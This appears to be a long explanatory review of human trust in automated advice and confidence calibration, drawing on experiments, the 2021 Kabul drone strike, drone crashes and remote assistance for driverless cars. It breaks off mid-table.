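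People with very little knowledge or experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closest to trusting it the right amount.

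However, the curve shows how often people changed their answers, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The experts' end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Most importantly, many participants could hardly do the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart lose little accuracy by taking advice.

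Horowitz and Kahn also report that people with more self-confidence were less likely to change their answers. They measured self-confidence by scores in the practice rounds, not by asking people how confident they felt. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This difference may be an effect of confidence, but it may also be that skilled people needed advice less.

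Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

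The cadets were right more often to begin with, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public. This gave them more opportunities to be misled, because wrong advice can only contradict a right answer. Their advantage in resisting wrong advice is therefore probably real, though the reason for it is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may have helped, but the cadets also volunteered for the study and took it three years after the public did.

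According to the same study, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure looks misleading. The analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as all their easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with them. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched, so a cadet who was already right and heard the AI confirm it would count as having rejected correct advice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether cadets are too reluctant to accept a correction.

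### Advice from people and advice from machines

Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people defer more to machines than to other people. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) compared the two in an online study of 295 people, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*. Participants looked at 80 faces and judged whether each was a photograph or computer-generated. Half were told that the advice they received came from people, and half that it came from AI. In both groups, half of the advice was wrong.

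The supposed source of the advice made no clear difference. Accuracy was 67% with human advice and 66% with AI advice, and people's answers matched the advice about equally often. They matched correct advice on 30.3 faces out of 40 and wrong advice on 17.3 out of 40. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, following it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the advice would have shown almost the same difference between correct and wrong advice. In an earlier study without advice, accuracy on such faces was 67%, which would match correct advice on about 27 faces and wrong advice on about 13. The advice seems to have raised agreement by roughly 4 faces out of 40, whether it was right or wrong.

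Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Meta-d′, which measures the evidence reflected in these ratings, averaged 0.09 with human advice and 0.13 with AI advice. Pearson and colleagues take these positive values as a sign that people had some insight into their own accuracy, and confident answers were right more often. But d′, which measures how well people did the task itself, was 0.94 with human advice and 0.87 with AI advice. If the two measures are comparable, the ratios of meta-d′ to d′ are about 0.10 and 0.15, so people's confidence reflected only about 10% to 15% of the evidence behind their answers. The difference in insight between the groups is well within the margin of error.

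People also seem to be poor judges of how much they rely on advice. Those who told Pearson and colleagues that they had always used the advice gave answers that matched it on only 50 of the 80 faces, while those who said they had not used it matched it on 44. This is a reason for caution about what participants reported in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military participants discussed moral dilemmas with a robot or a human adviser. Many of those with the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. They may well be warier of machines on moral questions than on factual ones, but people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so.

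### Tired operators and automatic cues

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested 36 serving military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*). The personnel searched sonar images for particular objects and rated their confidence in each one they reported. In real missions, the navy uses such ratings to help decide what to send to investigate.

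Each operator did four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of them, software drew dashed circles around possible targets, without a confidence rating. It circled some harmless objects and missed some real targets, and operators had to accept or reject each circle. They did the other session without the software, while rested.

| Sessions with the software | Rested | About half past midnight | 7 a.m. the next day |
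|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Area under type 2 ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in false alarms, out of 5 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the software, out of 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |

The operators found as many targets when exhausted as when rested, but their resolution (how well their confidence separated real targets from false alarms) got worse. They became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in real finds stayed the same. An officer who checked only the number of targets found would have missed this change.

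The evidence that resolution fell is moderate. The results were about five times as likely if resolution differed between the rested session and the last one as if it did not. Each session contained only five targets of the main type. The tired sessions always came last, so repetition could have contributed to the change. The area under the curve covers only objects that operators reported. They gave no rating for seabed where they reported nothing, so the experiment could not detect an operator who was sure a mined area was clear.

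The operators' steady performance can't be attributed to the software, because none of them did a session without it while tired. When rested, they found 79% of targets both with and without it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, operators without cues also kept finding targets through a night without sleep. Smith and colleagues think training and practice more likely explain the steady performance.

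These results do not fit well with the idea that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Trust in the software fell overnight and people became surer of some of their mistakes, yet they did not start to reject more of its cues. Perhaps the changes were too small to change many decisions, or tired people kept accepting and rejecting cues out of habit. In either case, asking operators how much they trusted the system would have been a poor way to predict how they used it.

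### Whether higher risk makes people rely on machines more

All these studies concern serious work or resemble it, but none varied the stakes.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers varied | Confidence in each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Imagined drone strikes | Agreement, and the robot's appearance | Rated before and after advice |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Imagined enemy aircraft | Difficulty, and the adviser's type and testing | Not rated |
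| Kahn and colleagues | The same | The same, with cadets | Not rated |
| Pearson and colleagues | Real or computer-generated faces | Human or AI advice, right or wrong | Rated after advice |
| Smith and colleagues | Simulated search for undersea threats | Hours awake, and cues when rested | Rated for each object reported |

Before the task began, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike. Participants said they took the task seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss their behaviour as carelessness. But no comparison group did the same task with low stakes, so the results can't show whether the thought of killing made people more or less willing to defer to the automated adviser.

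Wheatcroft and colleagues cite two studies of risk. Perkins and colleagues found that people at high risk relied less on automation, while Lyons and Stokes found that they preferred it to a human helper. Both findings can be true, since someone can become warier of a machine and even warier of other people. Horowitz and Kahn report that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. They base this on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A well-known review, *Humans and Automation* (1997), lists risk among the influences on whether people use automation, but warns that these influences interact and that people differ too much for easy prediction.

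Part of the disagreement may come from asking how risk affects reliance in general, when the right answer depends on what the machine recommends. Suppose again that a missed hazard costs 99 times as much as a needless intervention, so a supervisor should step in when the chance of a hazard exceeds 1%. The machine, which is right 95% of the time, reports that all is well. The supervisor is 60% sure there is a hazard. By the formula for disagreements, the chance of a hazard is about 7%, so the supervisor should step in even though the machine is much more likely to be right.

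Suppose the roles are reversed, so that the supervisor is 95% sure that all is well when an alarm that is right only 60% of the time goes off. The chance of a hazard is again about 7%, so the supervisor should again step in, this time following the alarm even though it is less reliable than the supervisor. If a missed hazard and an unnecessary intervention are equally bad, the supervisor should leave the machine alone in both cases.

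High stakes should therefore make people overrule an accurate machine that reports no danger and follow an inaccurate one that warns of danger. Risk should increase reliance in experiments where following the machine is the cautious choice and reduce it where following the machine is the dangerous choice. Participants in both kinds of experiment could be behaving sensibly. Comparing people's trust in the machine with their self-confidence is enough to explain their reliance only when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

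Holbrook's participants did respond to the direction of the advice. The odds of changing "enemy" to "civilian" were about 1.6 times those of the reverse, and the odds of changing from firing to withdrawing were more than twice those of the reverse. The difference in identifications could have arisen because ticks and tildes were not equally easy to remember, but that would not explain the larger difference in decisions to fire, which relied on the same memory. Some reluctance to kill probably played a part, although the robot also repeated its opinion just before that decision.

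To test how stakes affect confidence as well as reliance, researchers would have to show every participant the same images and advice, and change only how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are. The advice would have to include false alarms and false reassurance, and participants would have to rate their confidence before and after receiving it.

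## Military drone crews and commanders who were sure and wrong

Investigations of real strikes and crashes show how people judge under real danger, which experiments with imagined targets can't do. But investigators rarely have confidence ratings, and "overconfidence" can mean several things in their reports. Someone may have overestimated the chance of being right, looked too little for contrary evidence, or acted on too little certainty. These faults can occur separately. For example, a commander who is right 70% of the time when 70% sure is perfectly calibrated at that level, but should still hold fire if the rules require near certainty.

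### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack.

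General Kenneth McKenzie, head of the responsible command, later gave a timed account of the day in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some conflicting. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan affiliate of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that the military linked to the group, and Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8:52 a.m.

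The drones followed the car for the next eight hours. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 partly redacted pages of the command's own investigation to show how analysts interpreted what they saw. NZ Herald and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* add some of the innocent explanations for what the analysts saw.

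| What the drones showed | How the military read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a suspected compound | A link to ISIS-K | The home of Ahmadi's boss, whose laptop he was collecting |
| Men unload bags and jugs at another building | A match with a report that a cell leader was dropping off supplies | The aid group's office |
| Men carefully load containers into the car | Explosives | Probably water |
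| The car makes many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| A man in a courtyard approaches the car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |

The match with the report about supplies was a coincidence. There were 60 reports in 36 hours, an average of one every 36 minutes, so a car running errands all day was likely to do something that seemed to fit one of them.

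The team suspected the car from its first stop, but the public record doesn't show exactly when they became certain. Officials were ready to authorize a strike by the time the car backed into a walled courtyard near the airport at 4:51 p.m. According to McKenzie's timings, the missile hit two minutes later.

By then, some evidence weighed against the strike. One person told the command's investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack would not happen until the next day, but that the team worried about losing the car. Children were also visible on the military's video two minutes before launch, though Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, told reporters that this was "100 percent not obvious" without looking for it. Khan reports that a CIA drone also observed children moments before impact, but the CIA's analysts were not sitting with the strike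 team, and their warning did not arrive in time.

### What officials said afterwards

On the day of the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) said it was "confident we successfully hit the target" and had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Yet Khan found that several officers had learned within about 20 minutes that analysts could see possible civilian casualties on the video. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead. An update later that day admitted that there might be civilian casualties but did not mention this conclusion.

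The next day, a general described the car as "known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat" in a Pentagon briefing broadcast by CNN (2021). General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, was a little more careful on 1 September, saying "At this point, we think" before he called it a "righteous strike", according to Monroe's *FLASHBACK*. Later reports, including Khan's, repeated "righteous" without the qualification. On 10 September The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker, but three days later the Pentagon's spokesman said the strike had prevented an attack and "nothing's changed about that view", as Good Morning America reported. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September.

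Officials had stayed confident partly because the missile strike produced a fireball, which seemed to show that the car was full of explosives. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Just Security asks whether the military had taken exploding gas tanks in earlier strikes as proof that it had hit a bomb-maker. If so, crews would have become more confident in their judgement by counting mistakes as successes.

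### What the inquiry found

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The Pentagon kept the full report secret, but the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it on one page. It concludes that those involved believed the car was a threat and broke no law, and it attributes the mistake to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for, interpret or remember evidence in ways that support an existing belief. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound. Janes quotes his view that the failure lay in connecting it to a particular house and car.

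Confirmation bias can raise a probability without any real evidence. Each new observation should change the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the car is a threat ÷ chance of seeing it if the car is innocent)

If the analysts had started with a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that the car was part of the plot, and then seen five things that an attacker and an aid worker were equally likely to do, the probability should have stayed at 10%. But if they judged each one twice as likely to come from an attacker, the odds would have doubled five times, to 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours. But if the analysts were reading neutral events as suspicious, watching longer would only have made them more certain.

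The strike team also searched too little for contrary evidence, although they had plenty of video. The car visited the aid group's office twice, and nobody on the team found out whose office it was. McKenzie said that his forces tracked many other people that day, but none as closely, because drones were limited and this seemed a good lead. According to Said in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), they never tracked the Corolla they should have been following. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had first stopped. The strike team's confidence in the wrong car may therefore have led the military to miss a chance to find the right one.

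It is harder to say whether the standard for acting was too low. McKenzie said the team needed "reasonable certainty", which Just Security contrasts with the "near certainty" required for many other strikes. Neither standard has a published percentage. Under the rule for stepping in, p > F ÷ (F + M), fear of another bombing lowers the standard. If M is the roughly 183 deaths at the airport gate and F is the ten deaths in the courtyard, the threshold is 10 ÷ 193, or about 5%. The law of war does not let commanders trade civilian lives this way, and the calculation leaves out other ways to protect the airport, such as closing the gates, which the military also did. If the attack was not due until the next day, waiting would have been less dangerous than the team assumed.

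A higher standard, such as near certainty, might not have saved Ahmadi's family. McKenzie said the team were "convinced" there were no civilians in the area, and people who are wrongly convinced can still meet that standard. The evidence that the team misjudged the probability and searched poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that the standard they used caused the deaths.

### The Reaper pilot at Kandahar

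Drone pilots can be overconfident about their own skill as well as about a target. In February 2016 a Reaper crashed 900 feet short of the runway at Kandahar Airfield in Afghanistan, and Air Force investigators partly blamed the pilot's overconfidence, according to Air Force Times (2017). The pilot was practising for an engine failure, an exercise in which the pilot reduces power, descends towards the runway as if the engine had stopped, and then makes a low pass instead of landing.

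The pilot set the power too low, so the aircraft descended too steeply. The sensor operator, the other crew member, pointed out that it was low. The runway was visible on the screen, but the pilot could not find it, and the sensor operator told him it was "way out in front of you". When the pilot tried to climb away, the aircraft was about 17 knots too slow and sinking at 880 feet a minute. It crashed at a cost of $12.3 million, but nobody was hurt.

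The investigators said that overconfidence had led the pilot to overestimate his proficiency and rely too much on past experience. He had 373 hours on the Reaper but had flown only twice in the previous 30 days. He thought this was enough to stay proficient, but his squadron commander disagreed. These findings mainly suggest that he was too confident in his own ability. They don't show that he was too sure of this particular approach, and his remarks at the time suggest growing doubt: "Power's too low. Now it's too high."

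There is better evidence that he checked too little. He decided when to break off largely by his "internal clock" and by landmarks he expected to see, instead of asking for regular altitude readings or agreeing on a minimum altitude beforehand. He also seems to have been willing to continue with too little certainty. Breaking off a practice approach costs almost nothing. Even if it cost $12,300, a thousandth of the cost of the crash, under the formula he should break off once the chance of crashing exceeded about 0.1%.

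Labels like this depend a good deal on the investigator. In another crash, a Reaper stalled just short of a runway after an oil leak, and the U.S. Air Force investigation listed the pilot's "lack of assertiveness" as a contributing factor. Both findings may be correct, but after a crash an investigator can easily find either too much confidence or too little in what the pilot did.

### A drone that was no longer on the ground

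A crew can also be wrong because something they correctly believed has just stopped being true. On 13 June 2018 a Watchkeeper, a British surveillance drone, crashed at West Wales Airport after its crew cut the engine because they believed it had landed. Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstructed the crew's decision in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, using the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In this model, information from the world activates a schema, a mental template built from experience. The schema guides what people do and where they look, which determines what information they get next. With the help of four specialists, the researchers sorted the contents of the official accident report into information from the world, schemas and actions, and then built a second model of what should have happened.

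The drone was landing automatically in a crosswind. It touched the runway, but its landing system did not sense the contact, so the drone began to climb for another attempt. Meanwhile, air traffic control told the crew that the drone had touched down, which probably led them to think the landing was complete. The drone had also drifted off the runway, and its camera, which faced backwards as it normally does during landing for protection, showed grass that seemed to be standing still.

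The crew knew from trials that a Watchkeeper slows much faster on grass and that they would have to cut the engine quickly. The pilot tried to abort the landing four seconds after the automation had aborted it, got no response, and cut the engine two seconds later. The drone fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

The crew were too confident that the drone was on the ground, but they had good reasons, since it had been there a few seconds before. They also failed to check the flight display, which showed the automatic abort and a rising altitude. Lynch and colleagues point out that the alert was hard to notice and that the crew had only about six seconds. The need to act fast on grass had probably lowered how certain the crew felt they needed to be before stopping the engine. That made sense if the drone had landed, but stopping the engine of a flying aircraft is very hard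 to undo. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew overrode an automatic system that was by then flying the drone to safety.

Lynch and colleagues inferred the schemas from the accident report and did not interview the crew. The model makes the crew's decision understandable, but it can't show how sure each crew member was, and another model might fit the same facts.

### Why accidents can't measure calibration

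Accident investigations alone cannot show how well crews' confidence matches their accuracy, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong. Suppose one air force's crews make 1,000 decisions, are 95% sure each time and are right 950 times. They are perfectly calibrated, but investigators will find 50 cases in which a crew was 95% sure and wrong. If another air force's crews make 1,000 decisions with the same confidence but are right only 700 times, investigators will find 300 such cases. Any single case could look the same in both air forces. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often equally confident crews were right, and nobody investigates the decisions that turned out right.

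The same problem affects collections of accidents. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 US military drone accidents in which 38% of the causal factors were unsafe acts, and 53% of those acts were errors of judgement or decision. These errors therefore made up about 20% of the causal factors, but this figure doesn't measure the share of all decisions that were poor.

McKenzie made a similar point in defence of his forces. He cited a successful strike in Nangarhar province days earlier, which the U.S. Department of Defense said had killed two ISIS-K members, and said his forces had also thwarted attacks the public never heard about. He was right that one terrible mistake doesn't establish an error rate. But a military's own count of its successes isn't reliable either, since the Kabul strike was counted as one for 19 days. The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept that there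 had probably been 350 to 400 comparable strikes in Pakistan with no documentary evidence. Some of those may be mistakes that nobody discovered, so the known accidents could make crews look worse or better than they are.

According to a leaked document that The Intercept published in 2015, nearly nine in ten of the people killed in airstrikes during five months of one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. This figure can't be compared with how sure the crews were of their targets, because it counts people killed rather than targets misidentified. A crew may have identified its target correctly even if the strike also killed several bystanders.

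Investigators have to reconstruct confidence afterwards, even in the cases they do examine. The people Said interviewed already knew that the strike had killed children, so they may have remembered more doubt than they had felt. But they had a reason to remember less doubt, because the rules allowed the strike only if they had been reasonably certain. Hindsight also affects investigators, because anyone who knows about the children will find them more easily on the video. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said acknowledges that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to judge in hours.

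### How confidence passes through a team

Accident reports can show how one person's judgement becomes a whole team's certainty. Sami Said, the Pentagon's investigator, called the Kabul strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). One danger is that doubts disappear as people pass on conclusions. Suppose one analyst is 80% sure that a house belongs to ISIS-K. A second is 80% sure that a car stopping there is part of the plot, if the first is right, and a third is 80% sure that the car is carrying explosives, if both are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A commander who hears only "explosives from an ISIS-K house" may feel far surer than that, even though none of the analysts was overconfident.

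Once people accept a conclusion, they also change what they think they need to check. After the military decided that Ahmadi was a terrorist, it suspected the man in the courtyard largely because he was with Ahmadi. A second look at that man might have raised doubts about the judgement of Ahmadi, but the military had already used that judgement to explain who the man was.

More people in the room don't help much if they all rely on the same evidence. The five people in the Watchkeeper's control station were watching the same video and could hear each other, so their judgments weren't independent. If they had been, and each person had a 10% chance of misjudging whether the drone had landed, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 landings. When the pilot announced that he would cut the engine, a spare pilot immediately repeated "engine cut", which may have sounded like confirmation but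 added no information about where the drone was.

Rank can keep people from voicing doubts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023, when an overbearing supervisor made an inexperienced pilot's errors worse. At Kandahar, the sensor operator did speak up about the altitude, but the pilot had not said at what height he would break off the approach, so the sensor operator had no agreed limit at which to tell him to stop.

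## Remote staff who advise driverless cars

Remote staff who advise driverless cars usually spend a few seconds on each car, whereas the drones over Kabul followed one car for eight hours. The staff receive a question from a car they have never seen before, look at its camera feeds, answer, and wait for the next request. This gives them little time to build on a wrong idea, but also little time to notice one.

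### Advising, monitoring and driving

Remote work on driverless vehicles can mean very different things, and the difference decides what a person's confidence is about.

| Role | What the person does | Who has to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Answers a question or suggests a path, and the car decides how to move | The car |
| Monitoring | Watches one or more cars and decides whether to step in | The person |
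| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link | The person |

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The replies mostly describe staff who advise the vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its specialists cannot steer or brake, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's vehicles can propose a maneuver outside their pre-approved behavior for a remote worker to approve. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet and can see and hear what a car's sensors pick up, but give guidance only when a car requests it. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over only when the car has almost stopped, and the car then limits them to 10 mph.

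According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to an available agent with the right training. The agent replies, the car uses or rejects the reply, and the agent becomes available for other requests. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they settle the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Agents also deal with the aftermath of accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

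Remote advice works only if the car can detect when its confidence in a decision should be low. If the car makes a wrong decision with high confidence, it sends no request, so nobody can correct it. The car's resolution, meaning how well its confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, therefore determines which of its mistakes a person sees. The agent's task is simpler in one respect, because a request shows that a decision is needed. Participants in the drone experiment had the same help when the recording paused.

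People who monitor cars have to spot problems themselves. In Bogg and Birrell's study of remote monitoring, an alert reduced unnecessary interventions. That is an improvement if people still step in when they should, but they may learn to wait for the alert and miss hazards that don't set it off.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, signals that require drivers to stop under Texas law. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding.

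An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

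The agent's answer was wrong, and the situation was dangerous. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry, so bad conditions do not explain the mistake. The NTSB does not report what the agent could see, how long the agent took or how sure the agent felt, so the case is evidence of an error by a remote worker, but not of overconfidence.

Four vehicles had already passed the bus when the agent replied. If the agent could see them on the screen, they could have suggested that the bus's signals were off. The question may also have caused trouble because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were off.

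A yes-or-no question about a fact also gives the agent no way to express doubt. An agent who is 80% sure that the signals are off can honestly answer "No", but a 20% chance that they are on is far too high for the car to drive past. The agent answers according to what is most likely, but driving past is safe only if the remaining risk is small enough, so the result can be reckless even when neither the agent nor the car is overconfident.

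The formula for disagreements with an automated adviser also works when the machine is the one receiving advice. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 90% when it stops, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance is:

0.90 × 0.05 ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 32%

If passing a bus with active signals is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the signals are active exceeds 1%. A single "No" would justify driving on only if agents gave a wrong answer less than about once in 900 such questions. These numbers are invented, but they show how accurate agents must be before a single "No" should override a well-founded suspicion. Looking at the bus again or waiting a few more seconds would barely delay the car.

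### Advice that works as permission

The companies' main safeguard against bad advice is that the car can reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross its path. Senator Markey's office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

The claim may hold for some errors but not others. The car could check the agent's suggestion against its own evidence about the cyclist. In Austin, the car's question was about something its perception had left uncertain, so it could reject the answer only by relying on that same perception. For questions like this one, the agent's reply works as permission to go, even though the car does all the driving.

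The other school-bus incidents cannot all be assumed to be mistakes by remote staff. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened a new query on 9 November 2026 into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The defect is that cars may slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. A wrong answer from an agent can cause this, as it did in Austin, but so can the software alone.

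### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to California's transport regulator. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. From about 5 p.m. the cars sent far more requests than usual, and agents took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

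Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96% of them, the car eventually continued on its own, and people had to retrieve the others. The total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so it does not measure how often cars were waiting for an agent. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car.

One agent for 43 cars can be enough when cars get into difficulty at different times and for different reasons. In a power cut, many cars need the same advice at the same time. One car that waits needlessly at a junction causes a short delay, but dozens of them can hold up a fire engine. In the formula for stepping in, F (the harm from needless caution) rises with every car that stops. The best threshold for one car therefore depends on what the others are doing, which an agent who sees one junction at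 a time cannot easily judge.

Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in such requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. The second change leaves more of these decisions to the cars, which is sensible if they handle dark junctions well, as Waymo says they did in the vast majority of cases that day. The filing gives no error rate for the agents' answers, so we don't know whether the rush made the answers less accurate as well as slower.

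A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that what a car does while it waits for a remote agent's reply should affect how engineers classify it. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop would count as level 4, the category for cars that manage their own failures. A car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, would arguably belong in level 3, in which a person must be ready to take over. On that view, the agents whose replies the San Francisco cars were waiting for were part of what made the system work, and the word "advice" understates their role.

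### What a remote worker doesn't see

A driver builds situation awareness continuously. Someone driving along East Oltorf Street might have seen the bus slow down and children waiting on the pavement. An agent who joins after the car has stopped sees none of this unless the system replays it.

Like a drone's remote operator, the agent cannot feel the vehicle move or lean forward to see around a parked van. Whether the agent can hear anything from the car depends on the company. Zoox's staff can hear what the car's microphones pick up. The car also has sensors that no driver has, so the agent may know things that a person at the scene would not.

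Missing a cue does the most harm when its absence suggests safety. Suppose there is an even chance that a bus's lights are flashing, and that people never see flashing lights when there are none. Suppose also that someone in the driver's seat would notice flashing lights 99% of the time. If that person sees none, the chance that the lights are flashing is 1%. But suppose a remote worker would notice them only 70% of the time because of glare and a small video image. If the remote worker sees none, the chance that the lights are flashing is 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or 23%.

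When the remote worker and the driver both see a bus without flashing lights, the remote worker should be 77% sure that the signals are off and the driver 99% sure. But the remote worker can't tell from the picture that they should be less sure. They would have to know how often the camera hides active lights, and most people learn how reliable their eyes are from ordinary driving. Confidence can therefore stay the same while accuracy falls. This explanation is plausible, but the company letters and accident reports can't confirm it for remote staff because they contain no confidence ratings.

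### How old the picture is

Waymo reports a median one-way delay, or latency, of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and remote workers at its American centers, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds. Senator Markey's office found that delays varied and that each company decided for itself how much delay is dangerous.

At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a vehicle travels about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. Those distances double with a remote driver, because the picture must reach the control center and the command must travel back, and the driver's reaction time adds to them. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a vehicle travels about 2.2 metres during a half-second round trip.

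Most of the delay in getting a remote agent's advice comes from the agent's thinking time. Waymo says the whole exchange takes a matter of seconds. If it takes five, another vehicle at 35 mph travels 78 metres between the car's request and the agent's answer, and moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would shorten this by about 3 metres. An answer that was correct for the image the agent saw can be wrong by the time it arrives, for example because a child has stepped off the pavement. The car has to catch such changes, and it is well placed to do so because its sensors can detect a moving child without help.

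Markey had asked for worst-case delays as well as averages, but Waymo answered with medians, which don't show the worst cases. It added that agents must escalate when delays become significant and that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if the connection is unstable. A remote worker can see that a video has frozen, but can't tell from the picture that it is one second old.

### Knowing what one has missed

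Missing cues would do less harm if remote workers could tell when their picture of a scene was incomplete, because they could then say they were unsure. Research on self-rated awareness gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Metacognitive monitoring and control in visual change detection* (McAnally, Morris and Best, 2017) cites a comparison of people's ratings of their own situation awareness with an objective test of it. The ratings rose with people's confidence and with how well they thought they had done, but did not correlate with the test. Self-ratings in the naval air-defence experiment followed the same pattern.

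McAnally and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging. In the first, ten staff and students at an Australian defence research organization looked at eight colored symbols on a screen like a radar display. After three seconds, the screen went grey for a quarter of a second. The symbols then reappeared, sometimes with one changed in shape. Participants said whether anything had changed and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Each did 480 trials without feedback on their answers.

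| | Changes in 25% of trials | Changes in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
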